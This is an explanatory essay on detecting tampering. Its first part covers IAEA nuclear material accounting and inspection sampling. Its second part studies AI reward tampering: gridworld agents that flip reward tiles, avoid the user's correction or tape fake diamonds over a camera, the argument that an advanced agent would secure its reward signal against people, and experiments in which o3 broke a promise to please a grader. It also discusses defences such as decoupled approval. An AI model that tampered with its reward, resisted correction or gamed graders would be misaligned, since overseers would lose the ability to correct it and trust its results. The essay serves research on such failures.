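The American polluters who cleaned up on sampling days knew the dates from a published calendar. Nuclear operators usually get some warning too. The standard agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. But it also lets the IAEA make some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

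Fuel factories have a more elaborate arrangement called the short notice random inspection. The operator sends details of its operations to an electronic "mailbox" almost as they happen, and inspectors arrive on a random date. By then the operator has already declared its figures for that day, so it can't wait to learn whether anyone is coming before deciding what to declare. Inspectors see only a few days' production directly, but each time the operator makes a declaration, they might still come to check it.

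Borrowed material needs a different response, because accurate counts at two plants can both include the same drums. Inspectors can visit both plants at the same time or within a short period.

Inspectors take small samples and send them abroad for measurement, either to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria or to approved laboratories in other member states. The operator can't touch those laboratories' instruments, but it may be able to influence what reaches them. For example, when inspectors want a surface wiped inside a *hot cell*, a shielded room for highly radioactive work, the operator's staff collect and pack the sample under an inspector's direction.

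### A loss in the world or a false entry in the accounts

Nuclear accounting compares the material that a plant should have with the material it reports having. The difference is *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

All four figures come from the operator. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative one is an apparent gain. If a plant holds only separate items, such as complete fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other value calls for an investigation. In plants that process powders, liquids or gases, some MUF is normal because every measurement has an error and some material stays behind in pipes and filters, where the operator can only estimate it.

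An operator can take advantage of this through *diversion into MUF*, which means removing material and then recording the reduced stock truthfully. The loss is visible in the accounts, but the operator hopes it will pass for measurement error. An operator could also reduce the MUF with unverified entries for waste or discarded material.

In *diversion into D*, the operator removes material and leaves the accounts unchanged. MUF stays at zero because the false closing figure still includes the removed material. Inspectors can detect this only by measuring the material and comparing their results with the operator's.

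The *difference statistic*, D, summarises that comparison. The IAEA (1982) sets out the calculation in volume 3 of the statistical part of its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, which it prepared with the statisticians J. L. Jaech and Rudolf Avenhaus. Inspectors divide the material into groups of similar items, called strata, and measure a random sample from each. For each item they subtract their own value from the operator's. They then multiply the average difference in a stratum by the number of items in it:

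*D*ₖ = *N*ₖ × average of (operator's value − inspector's value).

To get D, they add the *D*ₖ for opening stock and receipts and subtract the *D*ₖ for shipments and closing stock, as in the formula for MUF. With these signs, D estimates how much the operator's errors or falsehoods have raised MUF, and a negative D means the reported MUF is too low.

Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships 500 kg. Its closing stock is 100 cans that should hold 10 kg each. Someone has removed 50 g from every can, or 5 kg in all, but the operator still records 1,000 kg. Leaving measurement error aside for the moment,

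MUF = 1,000 + 500 − 500 − 1,000 = 0.

An inspector measures 20 cans and finds 9.95 kg in each. The average difference is 0.05 kg, and over 100 cans that makes 5 kg. Closing stock has a minus sign, so D = −5 kg and

MUF − D = 0 − (−5) = 5 kg.

The operator could have recorded the loss honestly, or hidden only part of it.

| Closing stock the operator records | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
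| 995 kg, the true amount | 5 kg | 0 | 5 kg |
| 998 kg | 2 kg | −3 kg | 5 kg |
| 1,000 kg | 0 | −5 kg | 5 kg |

Together, MUF and D distinguish a loss that appears in the operator's own books (top row) from a false report (bottom row). MUF−D gives the total in every case, because it is the inspector's estimate of what MUF would have been with correct figures.

MUF−D equals the amount removed whichever entry the operator falsifies. If the operator had recorded the opening stock as 995 kg instead of 1,000 and then removed 5 kg, the books would balance with a truthful closing stock of 995 kg, and D would again be −5 kg. MUF−D also equals the amount removed in a case from the IAEA's manual, where the operator understates both the opening and the closing stock so that inspectors might blame a badly calibrated instrument.

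The method depends on inspectors measuring something in each stratum. Where they measure nothing, they use the operator's figure, so their estimate includes any falsehood in it.

### Why inspectors combine the two statistics

Inspectors could test D first and, if it looked acceptable, test MUF separately. But D and MUF are not independent, as Avenhaus and Nakicenovic pointed out in *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, because both use the operator's measurements. Subtracting D from MUF therefore cancels many of the operator's errors.

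At a uranium fuel factory that the manual uses as an example, the standard deviation from measurement error was about 212 kg for MUF, 293 kg for D and 202 kg for MUF−D, which made MUF−D the most precise of the three. At a factory making fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides, the figures for plutonium were 3.3, 5.2 and 4.6 kg, so MUF was the most precise. However, an operator can set MUF to zero by writing down a false number.

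The manual reports that a test of MUF−D is more likely to detect a diversion than separate tests of D and MUF. *Verification of the Near Real Time Accountancy Data* (Avenhaus and Leitner, 1983) describes this test as the basis of the optimal procedure for a single accounting period, under appropriate assumptions.

### Measurement error, sample size and false alarms

With real instruments, D would vary even if nobody had removed anything. In the example of the 100 cans, suppose that each comparison between operator and inspector has a random error of 0.1 kg, which tends to average out as inspectors measure more cans. Suppose too that their instruments have a systematic error of 0.01 kg per can, the same for every can, which never averages out. Over the whole stock it amounts to 1 kg. If inspectors measure *n* cans, the standard deviation of D in kilograms is

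*σ* = √(100/*n* + 1).

Inspectors then choose a false-alarm rate, the chance of raising an alarm when nothing is missing. A lower rate requires a larger discrepancy before they act, so it also makes a real loss easier to miss. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of detecting the missing 5 kg from D is

Φ(5/*σ* − *z*),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and *z* is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 2.326 for 1%.

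| Cans measured | Standard deviation of D | Chance of detection, 5% false alarms | Chance of detection, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.1 kg | 25% | 9% |
| 25 | 2.2 kg | 72% | 46% |
| 100 | 1.4 kg | 97% | 89% |

More measurements help until systematic error dominates. If that error were 2.5 kg instead of 1 kg, measuring all 100 cans would detect the loss only 58% of the time, even if inspectors accepted a 5% false-alarm rate. In the manual's example of the mixed-oxide factory, inspectors wanted a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium with a test of D, but they could reach only about 50%, however many samples they took.

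The IAEA's *significant quantity* of plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. Large plants also have difficulty detecting such a loss from MUF. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its accounts, which is 8 kg if the plant has handled 800 kg. A test of MUF with a 5% false alarm rate would then detect the loss of a significant quantity only about 26% of the time.

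An alarm from the manual's statistical tests can show that a loss is larger than measurement error would explain, but it can't distinguish a diversion from a recording mistake or from material that nobody knew was still in the pipes.

### When the operator chooses where to take it

The calculation above assumed that the operator took the same amount from every can. An operator who expects an inspection can choose a different pattern. To make it likely that their sample will include at least one altered can, inspectors use the formula

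*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*d*)),

where *N* is the number of cans, *d* the number of altered ones and *β* the accepted chance of missing them all. The next table applies it to the same 5 kg, with *β* at 10%. The last row does not need the formula, because when every can is short, a sample of one is certain to include an altered can.

| How the 5 kg was removed | Altered cans | Cans to sample | Shortfall in each altered can |
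|---|---|---|---|
| Half of one can | 1 | 90 | 50% |
| 1 kg from each of 5 cans | 5 | 37 | 10% |
| 250 g from each of 20 cans | 20 | 11 | 2.5% |
| 50 g from every can | 100 | 1 | 0.5% |

If a large amount of material is missing from one can, inspectors may have to check many cans to find it, but a rough measurement will show the loss. If a small amount is missing from every can, they can check any can but need a precise measurement. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, instruments that measure radiation from a closed container typically have an uncertainty of 1% to 10%, compared with 0.1% to 1% for laboratory analysis of a sample. Inspectors therefore plan many quick measurements and a few precise ones.

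If material is missing from only some cans, D also varies more than it would with honest accounts, because it depends partly on which cans the inspector happens to pick. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* (1987) warns that planners who ignore this extra variation can greatly overestimate the chance of detection. The IAEA's manual allows for it when setting sample sizes.

Coverage has to be even across the plant for a similar reason. In one of the manual's calculations, an operator falsifies individual items to hide 60% of the amount inspectors are looking for. If every stratum gets enough inspection for a 95% chance of detecting the full amount, inspectors have an 83% chance of catching this. If one stratum gets only enough for a 50% chance, the operator can take all the hidden material from that stratum, and the overall chance falls to 34%. *Optimal Data Verification Tests* (Avenhaus, Battenberg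 and Falkowski, 1991) analyses this kind of contest between an inspector and a party that reports data. Random sampling helps the inspector because the operator can't learn in advance which cans are safe to alter.

### Material outside the accounts

MUF and D cover only the material that a state has declared. A secret plant with its own supply of uranium would have no effect on either. Lyman (2005) noted in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that crises in Iraq, North Korea and Iran had drawn attention to the IAEA's weakness in finding such plants. He argued that verifying declared material was still the foundation of the system.

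The discovery of undeclared material and activities in the early 1990s had already led the IAEA to ask whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. The model additional protocol it adopted in 1997 gives inspectors access to more places in countries that accept it. They can ask to see any building on a nuclear site they are already inspecting, usually with two hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces with clean cloth and have a laboratory look for particles of uranium or plutonium a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Some particles may remain after an operator has moved equipment out of a room, but inspectors need some reason to go to that room.

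Inspectors can also lose access. Seals and cameras maintain what the IAEA calls *continuity of knowledge*, unbroken evidence that the material inspectors measured earlier is still there and unchanged. This evidence lets them accept a sealed store without measuring everything again. But inspectors cannot examine passive seals without access. Equipment that normally transmits its data can store them as a backup, but inspectors cannot use those records until they can collect them.

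When inspectors return after a gap, they can measure what is present and start a new account, but they may not be able to establish what the operator produced or moved in the meantime. If 5 kg of material left during the gap and the IAEA accepted the remainder as its new opening stock, every later balance could close, because the new accounts would not cover the period when the loss occurred.

A gap in the data is most serious for material that inspectors can't easily measure again, such as spent fuel inside a welded canister. Some plants have an automatic system that compares the operator's declarations with the IAEA's own data just before an irreversible step like welding. The operator gets confirmation to proceed only if the data are complete and the two sets match.

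Shared equipment creates a weakness even when inspectors have full access. The IAEA sometimes uses the same instruments as an operator or a national authority, under an agreement that adds procedures to protect the agency's independence. A fault in a shared instrument, or an alteration to it, affects both sides' figures. Suppose the plant with 100 cans and its inspectors used one detector for the closing stock, and someone had adjusted it to read 0.5% high. Both would record about 1,000 kg when only 995 kg was there. MUF and D would both be zero, and only a measurement with separate equipment could reveal the missing 5 kg.

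## The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld: which designs reward tampering

Nuclear inspectors can't change what a government wants, so they concentrate on making interference visible. The designers of an AI agent, however, choose the objective it maximises, so they can look for one under which tampering gains the agent nothing. Everitt and colleagues took this approach because they expected a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defences that only isolate or encrypt its reward program.

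The rocks-and-diamonds example takes place in a *gridworld*, a toy environment of squares like a board game. An agent moves one square at a time and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. In the basic version, it earns one point at every step for each diamond in the goal area and loses one for each rock there.

Another version lets the agent alter this rule. The reward becomes

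*R* = *d* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *r* × (rocks in the goal area),

where *d* and *r* are each either +1 or −1. Two floor tiles control these values, and the agent flips a value by standing on its tile. Another square holds the user, who sets *d* to +1 and *r* to −1, as intended, whenever the agent visits. Both values start out wrong, so at first the rule pays for rocks.

Suppose the room contains one diamond and one rock.

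| What the agent does | *d* and *r* afterwards | What it delivers | Reward it receives per step | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and both tiles | −1 and +1 | The rock | 1 | −1 |
| Visits the user | +1 and −1 | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Flips the diamond tile | +1 and +1 | Both | 2 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the reward it receives will flip the tile and deliver both rocks and diamonds. Similarly, rats in a 1954 experiment pressed a button that stimulated the pleasure centre of their brains, and did this so persistently that they forgot to eat.

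The agent can tamper with the reward rule by stepping on a tile, or with the feedback that updates the rule by walking around the user to avoid correction. In another version of the gridworld, it can tamper with the rule's inputs by falsifying what its camera shows.

### How to draw an incentive

*Causal influence diagrams* show which of these acts a design could reward. A diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. A *decision node*, drawn as a square, represents a choice the agent makes. A *utility node*, drawn as a lozenge, represents a quantity the agent maximises, here the reward at one step. A *chance node*, drawn as a circle, represents anything else that can vary, such as the positions of the diamonds.

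An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node at the arrow's start can affect it, while an arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the starting node's value when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, because effects can't come before their causes.

In simplified notation, let *A*₁ be the agent's first action, *S*₂ the state of the room afterwards, *F*₂ the reward rule then in force, and *R*₂ the reward. Honest work follows the path

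*A*₁ → *S*₂ → *R*₂,

in which the agent moves a diamond and the rule pays for it. Flipping a tile follows the path

*A*₁ → *F*₂ → *R*₂,

in which the agent changes what the rule pays for.

An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. This is only possible if the diagram has a path along its arrows from a decision, through the node for that event, to a reward. Without such a path, the agent can't gain by influencing that node, however capable it becomes. The diagrams are therefore useful for planning ahead, whereas a defence that denies access has to be checked again whenever agents improve.

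The absence of a path rules out the incentive, but a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because it means only that the reward could depend on the node. For example, if the rule already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by changing it, even though the path is still there.

They can also identify a milder incentive. If every path from a node to the reward passes through one of the agent's later decisions, the agent can gain from influencing that node only by making it more informative. For example, a weather forecast affects a walker's comfort only through the decision to take an umbrella, so the walker benefits from a more accurate forecast but not from changing "rain" to "sun".

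### Judging plans by the present rule

Designers can remove the gain from altering the rule by having the agent judge every plan by the rule in force when it makes the plan. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimization* (RF stands for reward function) and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite themselves. In the gridworld, an agent that currently earns reward for rocks would judge each plan by how many rocks it delivers, so it would gain nothing by flipping the diamond tile.

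This cuts the arrow from *F*₂ to *R*₂. The rewards in the agent's calculation now come from *F*₁, which was settled before it acted. But a longer path can remain:

*A*₁ → *F*₂ → *A*₂ → *S*₃ → *R*₃.

A new rule would change the agent's next action, and therefore how many rocks end up in the goal area. An agent that takes this into account does best under the old rule by preventing any change. In the gridworld, it leaves the tiles alone, avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. The remedy stops the agent from rewriting its instructions, but makes it resist having them corrected.

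Designers can also cut this path by having the agent plan as though it would always follow the present rule, even though the rule may change. Such an agent has no reason to protect or alter the rule. In the gridworld, the user stands in the agent's way, so the agent walks through the user's square, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

It does so only because the user is in a convenient place. An agent indifferent to correction would not make a detour to receive it, and would not protect a correct rule from an accident. It may also waste work by pushing rocks into the goal area and then clearing them out to make room for diamonds. Designers who mainly want to be able to change the rule may accept these drawbacks. They may also get one kind of agent without choosing it, since earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning, a standard training method, tends to ignore future changes to the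 rule, while some versions of another method, SARSA, take them into account.

Both designs assume that the rule affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the rule, the agent might change the rule to convince them that it will cooperate. The rule must also score the state of the room, not the rule itself. An agent that plans for later changes also requires that the rule carry no information about how the room works. Otherwise, the agent could gain by altering the rule and learning from the user's reaction.

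### Learning from feedback without steering it

An agent indifferent to correction doesn't take into account that it may be corrected. A more ambitious design treats the user's feedback as evidence about what the user wants. The designers then have to make sure that the agent can't gain by producing the evidence itself, for example by writing its own software update and installing it in place of the manufacturer's.

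One way is to reward the agent for satisfying the user's actual wishes, *W*, which it never observes directly. Feedback, *D*, helps the agent estimate *W* and affects the reward only through the agent's later decisions. As with the weather forecast, the agent can therefore gain from changing the feedback only by making it more informative.

Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the user wants diamonds rather than rocks. If it delivers a diamond without asking, its expected reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per step. If it asks the user first and can trust the reply, it will deliver the right object and earn 1. If it forges a message approving of diamonds, it knows where the message came from, so it remains 80% sure and still expects 0.6.

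The weak point is the agent's model of how feedback relates to the user's wishes. The agent never observes these wishes, so it can't learn the relation from experience, and the designers have to specify it. They might assume that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want, but that doesn't specify what feedback looks like after an agent has tampered with it. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It may also go too far to get information, for example by forcefully interrogating the user to make the feedback more informative.

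Another way is to ask what the rule would have become if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the rule to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Its actions in the real room don't affect which rule is used to reward it, because that rule depends on what would have happened under the harmless policy.

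This removes the need to specify how feedback relates to wishes, as long as the agent can learn how users update the rule and users would update it the same way in both rooms. But if a user notices a fault only because of something the agent actually did, the agent may ignore the correction, since the user might never have made it in the imagined room. Both ways of learning can also take a lot of computation. Decoupled approval, a training method that needs less computation, has a similar aim and separates the action people judge from the action the agent takes.

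Everitt and colleagues suggest combining these designs with indifference. The agent would learn from feedback but plan as though its method of learning would never change. It would then have no reason to stop the user from replacing that method with a simple fixed rule if the learning went wrong.

### Paying for belief instead of appearances

Even a correct and well-protected reward rule depends on the information it receives. In the last version of the gridworld, the agent and the reward rule share a camera that shows only four nearby squares. The agent can add a fake diamond or rock to the picture by visiting certain tiles. The fakes stay in view as the agent moves, like drawings taped to the lens.

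Let *C*₂ be the relation between the room and the picture, and *O*₂ the picture itself. The tampering path is

*A*₁ → *C*₂ → *O*₂ → *R*₂.

The agent changes how the picture represents the room, so the picture shows diamonds that aren't there and the rule gives reward for them. The agent gets the most reward by covering the whole view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

In principle, a reward rule based on the full record of the agent's actions and observations could prevent this. It could reward the agent only for going up one square, then right, then stopping, which delivers the diamond in this version. But designers who know the right moves could program them directly and wouldn't need a reward.

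A more useful remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to base the reward on what the agent *believes* about the room. This belief is the agent's internal summary of everything it has seen and done, which it uses to predict what it will see next. If the agent has taped a drawing to the lens, an accurate belief would take that into account.

In a small example, the diamond starts outside the goal area, and an attempt to push it in succeeds 90% of the time. The camera shows a diamond in the goal area 95% of the time when one is there and 5% of the time when it isn't. At the end, the camera-based rule gives a reward of 1 if the picture shows a diamond in the goal area. The belief-based rule gives a reward equal to the agent's probability that the diamond is there.

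| Plan | True chance of success | Expected camera-based reward | Expected belief-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the diamond once | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Leave the diamond and tape a fake to the lens | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Push once, then tape a fake to the lens | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Push, look, and push again if the goal area seems empty | 0.986 | 0.94 | 0.986 |

The 0.86 in the top row is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05. Taping a fake earns more reward than any honest plan under the camera-based rule, and it takes less effort. The belief-based rule gives no reward for the fake unless the agent also does the work. An accurate belief, averaged over everything the agent might see, equals the true chance of success, so the agent can raise its expected reward only by making success more likely.

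In the bottom row, the agent looks once more before deciding whether to push again, and a clear lens lets it notice most of its failures. (The figures assume that a second push does no harm if the diamond is already in place.) So an agent that needs its camera has some reason to keep the lens clear. That reason disappears when the reward program has a separate camera, because the agent can then block that camera and still see through its own.

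The remedy cuts the arrow from *O*₂ to *R*₂, but the camera image still influences the belief, and the belief determines the reward. The action can therefore still affect the reward through the camera, and the argument that the agent won't tamper depends on its belief being accurate. Suppose the agent's model of the room doesn't allow for drawings on the lens, and the agent initially assigns a 5% chance to a diamond being in the goal area. It tapes a drawing of a diamond to the lens and treats each look as new evidence. Its belief rises to 50% after one look, 95% after two and 99.7% after three, although nothing in the room has moved.

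Agents usually learn such models by predicting future observations, so training encourages the model to represent the real diamond only if the diamond's position affects something the agent might later see. The gridworld meets this condition because the agent can clear its view by adding a fifth fake, which removes all the others.

The reward program must also be able to read the belief. One model might encode 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so retraining could reverse what the program rewards. An agent that anticipates this may resist further training, just as the agent in the earlier gridworld avoided the user. Reading a large neural network's belief raises the same problem as the diamond in the vault, because the designers need a direct translator rather than a human simulator.

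Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, calls the remedy unworkable in general because the designers would have to supply a perfect model of the world by hand. This claim goes further than the gridworld paper, which allows learned models as long as they represent the task. But Cohen is right that the difficulty lies in getting the model. An agent that has to learn its model also has to learn what its reward depends on, and its experience may fit more than one answer.

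### Why a capable agent might test its reward

That ambiguity is the basis of *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a 2022 paper by Cohen, Osborne and Hutter, who also worked on the gridworld. The paper argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would act on its incentive to tamper.

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives a simple version of the argument, in which a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the box or the number the camera reads.

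Both explanations predict every past reward perfectly, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, even after a million observations. To tell them apart, the agent has to create a situation in which they predict different rewards, for example by holding a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. If the reward matches the number on the paper, the agent learns that it should maximise the number shown to the camera.

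The experiment can be worth doing even if the agent thinks it will probably fail. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent gives the camera explanation a 1% chance, and it must give up one step's reward to run the test. If the camera explanation is right, the agent can earn 1 instead of 0.6 at every later step. Over *N* steps, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × *N*, which exceeds the 0.6 it gives up once *N* is above 150. An agent that plans 10,000 steps ahead would therefore expect to gain far more than it gives up, but one that plans ten steps ahead would not run the test.

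Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would then try to secure the camera against every possible disturbance, including people, and would use as much energy as it could get. The full argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen lists in an essay that also looks for ways they could fail.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | In narrow tasks such as chess, an agent can earn reward without asking where reward comes from |
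| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Designers keep its behaviour close to what people would do |
| It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward follows the physical signal | It has only ever seen a chessboard, so "winning earns reward" is much the simplest explanation |
| Testing the two hypotheses costs little | It plans only a short way ahead, or has stopped learning |
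| Where no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Designers seal the agent and its operator in a room together until the task ends |
| It can beat less capable agents in a contest that it is possible to win | It is only about as capable as people |

The first four assumptions lead the agent to experiment and to exploit what it finds. The fifth concerns whether it could reach the signal, and the sixth whether people could stop it. The conclusion about human survival therefore depends on more assumptions than the conclusion about tampering.

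Cohen thinks the second, third and fourth assumptions are the most likely to fail, but doubts that developers would avoid all six by accident. The assumption about bias seems the least secure. An agent trained mostly on honest work might strongly favour the hypothesis that reward follows the work, and nobody can derive the strength of that bias from the definition of reward. Cohen replies that an agent that dismissed a reasonable hypothesis without evidence would probably dismiss others the same way, which would make it less competent.

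### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

The argument assumes an agent that maintains explanations of its reward and chooses actions to increase that reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training will not usually produce such an agent. His claim concerns *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Developers use such methods to train language models.

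In these methods, reward changes the network from outside. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Training would reinforce the robot for pressing the button only if it had already tried doing so, or had already been choosing its actions for the sake of the reward. A robot with a one-in-a-million chance per run of stumbling on the button has only about a 1% chance of ever doing so in 10,000 runs.

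Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce agents that seek reward because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but people do not generally organise their lives around spreading theirs. And if the robot earns reward exactly when the rubbish is in the bin, training selects just as strongly for putting rubbish in bins as for seeking reward. A robot that came to value tidiness might even refuse to press the button, because doing so would make it value pressing buttons.

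Cohen's best reply is about tasks where an agent has to learn what counts as success. If trainers repeatedly give an agent an unfamiliar video game and let it play 50 times, it can do well only by working out what raises the score and then doing that. It might then use the same strategy outside games. Cohen also argues that people are poor evidence about systems trained purely on reward, because many human drives are innate.

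Turner and Cohen disagree partly about what training will produce when tasks are broad and agents are capable, and neither argument settles this. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise predicted reward, would take control of its reward signal, while Cohen accepts that an agent confined to chess might never think of doing so.

Turner's point also limits what the gridworld remedies can achieve. Everitt and colleagues examine only the objective that designers set, and leave open whether the trained system will pursue it. If agents do not automatically adopt reward as their goal, the same is true of a belief-based reward. Designers could remove every tampering path from the diagram and still train an agent that has some other reason to tamper.

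### What trained language models do

Language models have weakened one part of Turner's argument. The robot had no concept of reward when its training began, but pretraining exposes a language model to text about reward, graders and cheating before reinforcement learning starts. The model can therefore try a reward-focused strategy early on, and training can then strengthen it. Turner has acknowledged this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary training to make reward a system's main goal.

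A coding agent that writes special cases for known tests may be pursuing reward, or it may have learned a habit that used to earn reward, so this kind of cheating isn't conclusive evidence of either. Direct tampering with the reward has been much rarer in experiments. The models trained in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* altered their reward code in well under 1% of trials.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct measurement. A model that serves the grader and one that serves its developers behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. The paper therefore used synthetic documents to change what a model believed the grader rewarded, and compared its behaviour under opposite beliefs.

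In one scenario, the model had promised something to a supervisor and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completed tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. The choice was often explicit in the model's written reasoning. The model's tendency to do what the grader rewarded generally increased during reinforcement learning.

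Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They trained a copy to exploit flaws in its grading, and its average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33% to 86%. The measure therefore responds to training that should increase reward-seeking, which makes the o3 result more credible.

These results favour Cohen on one point, because they show that some trained models act on beliefs about what earns reward, and not only on habits that reward reinforced. Behaviour driven by a fixed habit of finishing tasks or keeping promises would not have changed so much when only the description of the grader changed. But a grader's preferences can also be evidence of what the developers want, so a model might follow them without valuing reward for its own sake.

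The experiment also does not show tampering. The model that broke its promise was completing a task it believed the grader would reward, and it did not interfere with the grader. Turner's stricter definition of a "reward optimizer" requires a system that reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. In the gridworld, such an agent would tape a fake diamond to the lens even if the real one were within reach.

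## Two training methods that remove the gain from tampering

The gridworld remedies change the objective that designers set, but leave open whether a trained agent will pursue it. Two methods from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) change the training procedure so that it doesn't reinforce tampering, even when nobody notices the tampering. In *decoupled approval* (2020), the supervisor gives feedback on an action other than the one the agent took. *Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA (2025), trains the agent on one step at a time.

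### A reward made of two blocks

In most simulated worlds an agent can't tamper with its reward, because the number goes straight to the training program. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional world without this secure connection. A program records each piece of feedback by moving one of a pair of blocks, and the training program reads the distance between them. The agent can push or throw either block like any other object, which is signal tampering in the channel.

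If the agent pushes the movable block, it corrupts only the next reading, because the program soon puts the block back in place. But pushing the base block corrupts every later reading, because the program keeps measuring from where the base used to be.

Kumar and colleagues meant REALab to work like a unit test in software. Developers could measure exactly how much tampering a training method produces in REALab before using the method where they can't measure this.

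### Asking about a different action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces decoupled approval. *Approval* here means the supervisor's judgement of how good an action is overall, including its later consequences, so training can maximise approval for each step separately.

The supervisor could judge every action before the agent carried it out, so that no action could affect its own score. But someone would then have to keep up with every step. Decoupled approval offers a similar protection without the wait:

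1. The agent's policy gives each possible action a probability.
2. The program draws one action from the policy, and the agent carries it out.
3. The program independently draws a second action, the *query*, from the same policy.
4. The supervisor scores the query. If the action taken has disturbed the feedback device, the training program receives a falsified score.
5. The training program uses that score to make the query more or less likely in future. It makes no use of the action taken.

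Suppose an agent can either work honestly, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback the supervisor gives. The table shows the score that reaches the training program in each case.

| Action taken | Score if the query is honest work | Score if the query is tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |
| Average, if both actions are equally likely | 6 | 5 |

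Ordinary training always uses the score for the action taken, so it compares 1 for honest work with 10 for tampering and reinforces tampering. With decoupled queries, it compares an average of 6 for honest work with 5 for tampering, so it reinforces honest work. Tampering still falsifies scores, but this raises both averages by the same 5 points.

### Why the corruption cancels

The same thing happens whatever the probabilities. Write *π*(*k*) for the probability of the query *k*, *δ*(*k*) for the approval it deserves and *c* for the corruption caused by the action taken. Let *g*(*k*) = ∇log *π*(*k*) be the change to the network's weights that makes *k* more likely. The policy-gradient method multiplies this change by the score, so the average update is

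E[(*δ*(*k*) + *c*) · *g*(*k*)] = E[*δ*(*k*) · *g*(*k*)] + E[*c*] · E[*g*(*k*)],

E[*g*(*k*)] = Σ *π*(*k*) · ∇*π*(*k*)/*π*(*k*) = ∇Σ *π*(*k*) = ∇1 = 0.

The first line can separate *c* from *g*(*k*) because the program draws the action and the query independently. The second line holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum can't change, which leaves only the deserved approval. In ordinary training the query is the action taken, so *c* depends on *k* and can't be separated from *g*(*k*).

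The corruption cancels on average, but it makes individual updates noisier. In the example, scores for the same query vary by 10 points depending on which action the agent took, while the difference that matters is 1 point. If both actions were equally likely, it would take about 200 scores for each query before that difference was twice its standard error.

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action. This version needs an extra correction because the program requests feedback on some actions more often than others, and so updates its estimates for those actions more often. Without the correction, the method can still settle on tampering.

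### Apples and blocks

In the main REALab experiment, the agent collected apples. Small ones were worth 1 point each. A large one, worth 10, lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small ones first.

The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards and had no specific mechanism for recognising or penalising tampering.

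| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning on approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning with decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient with decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
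| Ordinary, with true reward sent directly | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the bottom row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is presumably accidental. The best decoupled agent matched that rate and scored only about a point less.

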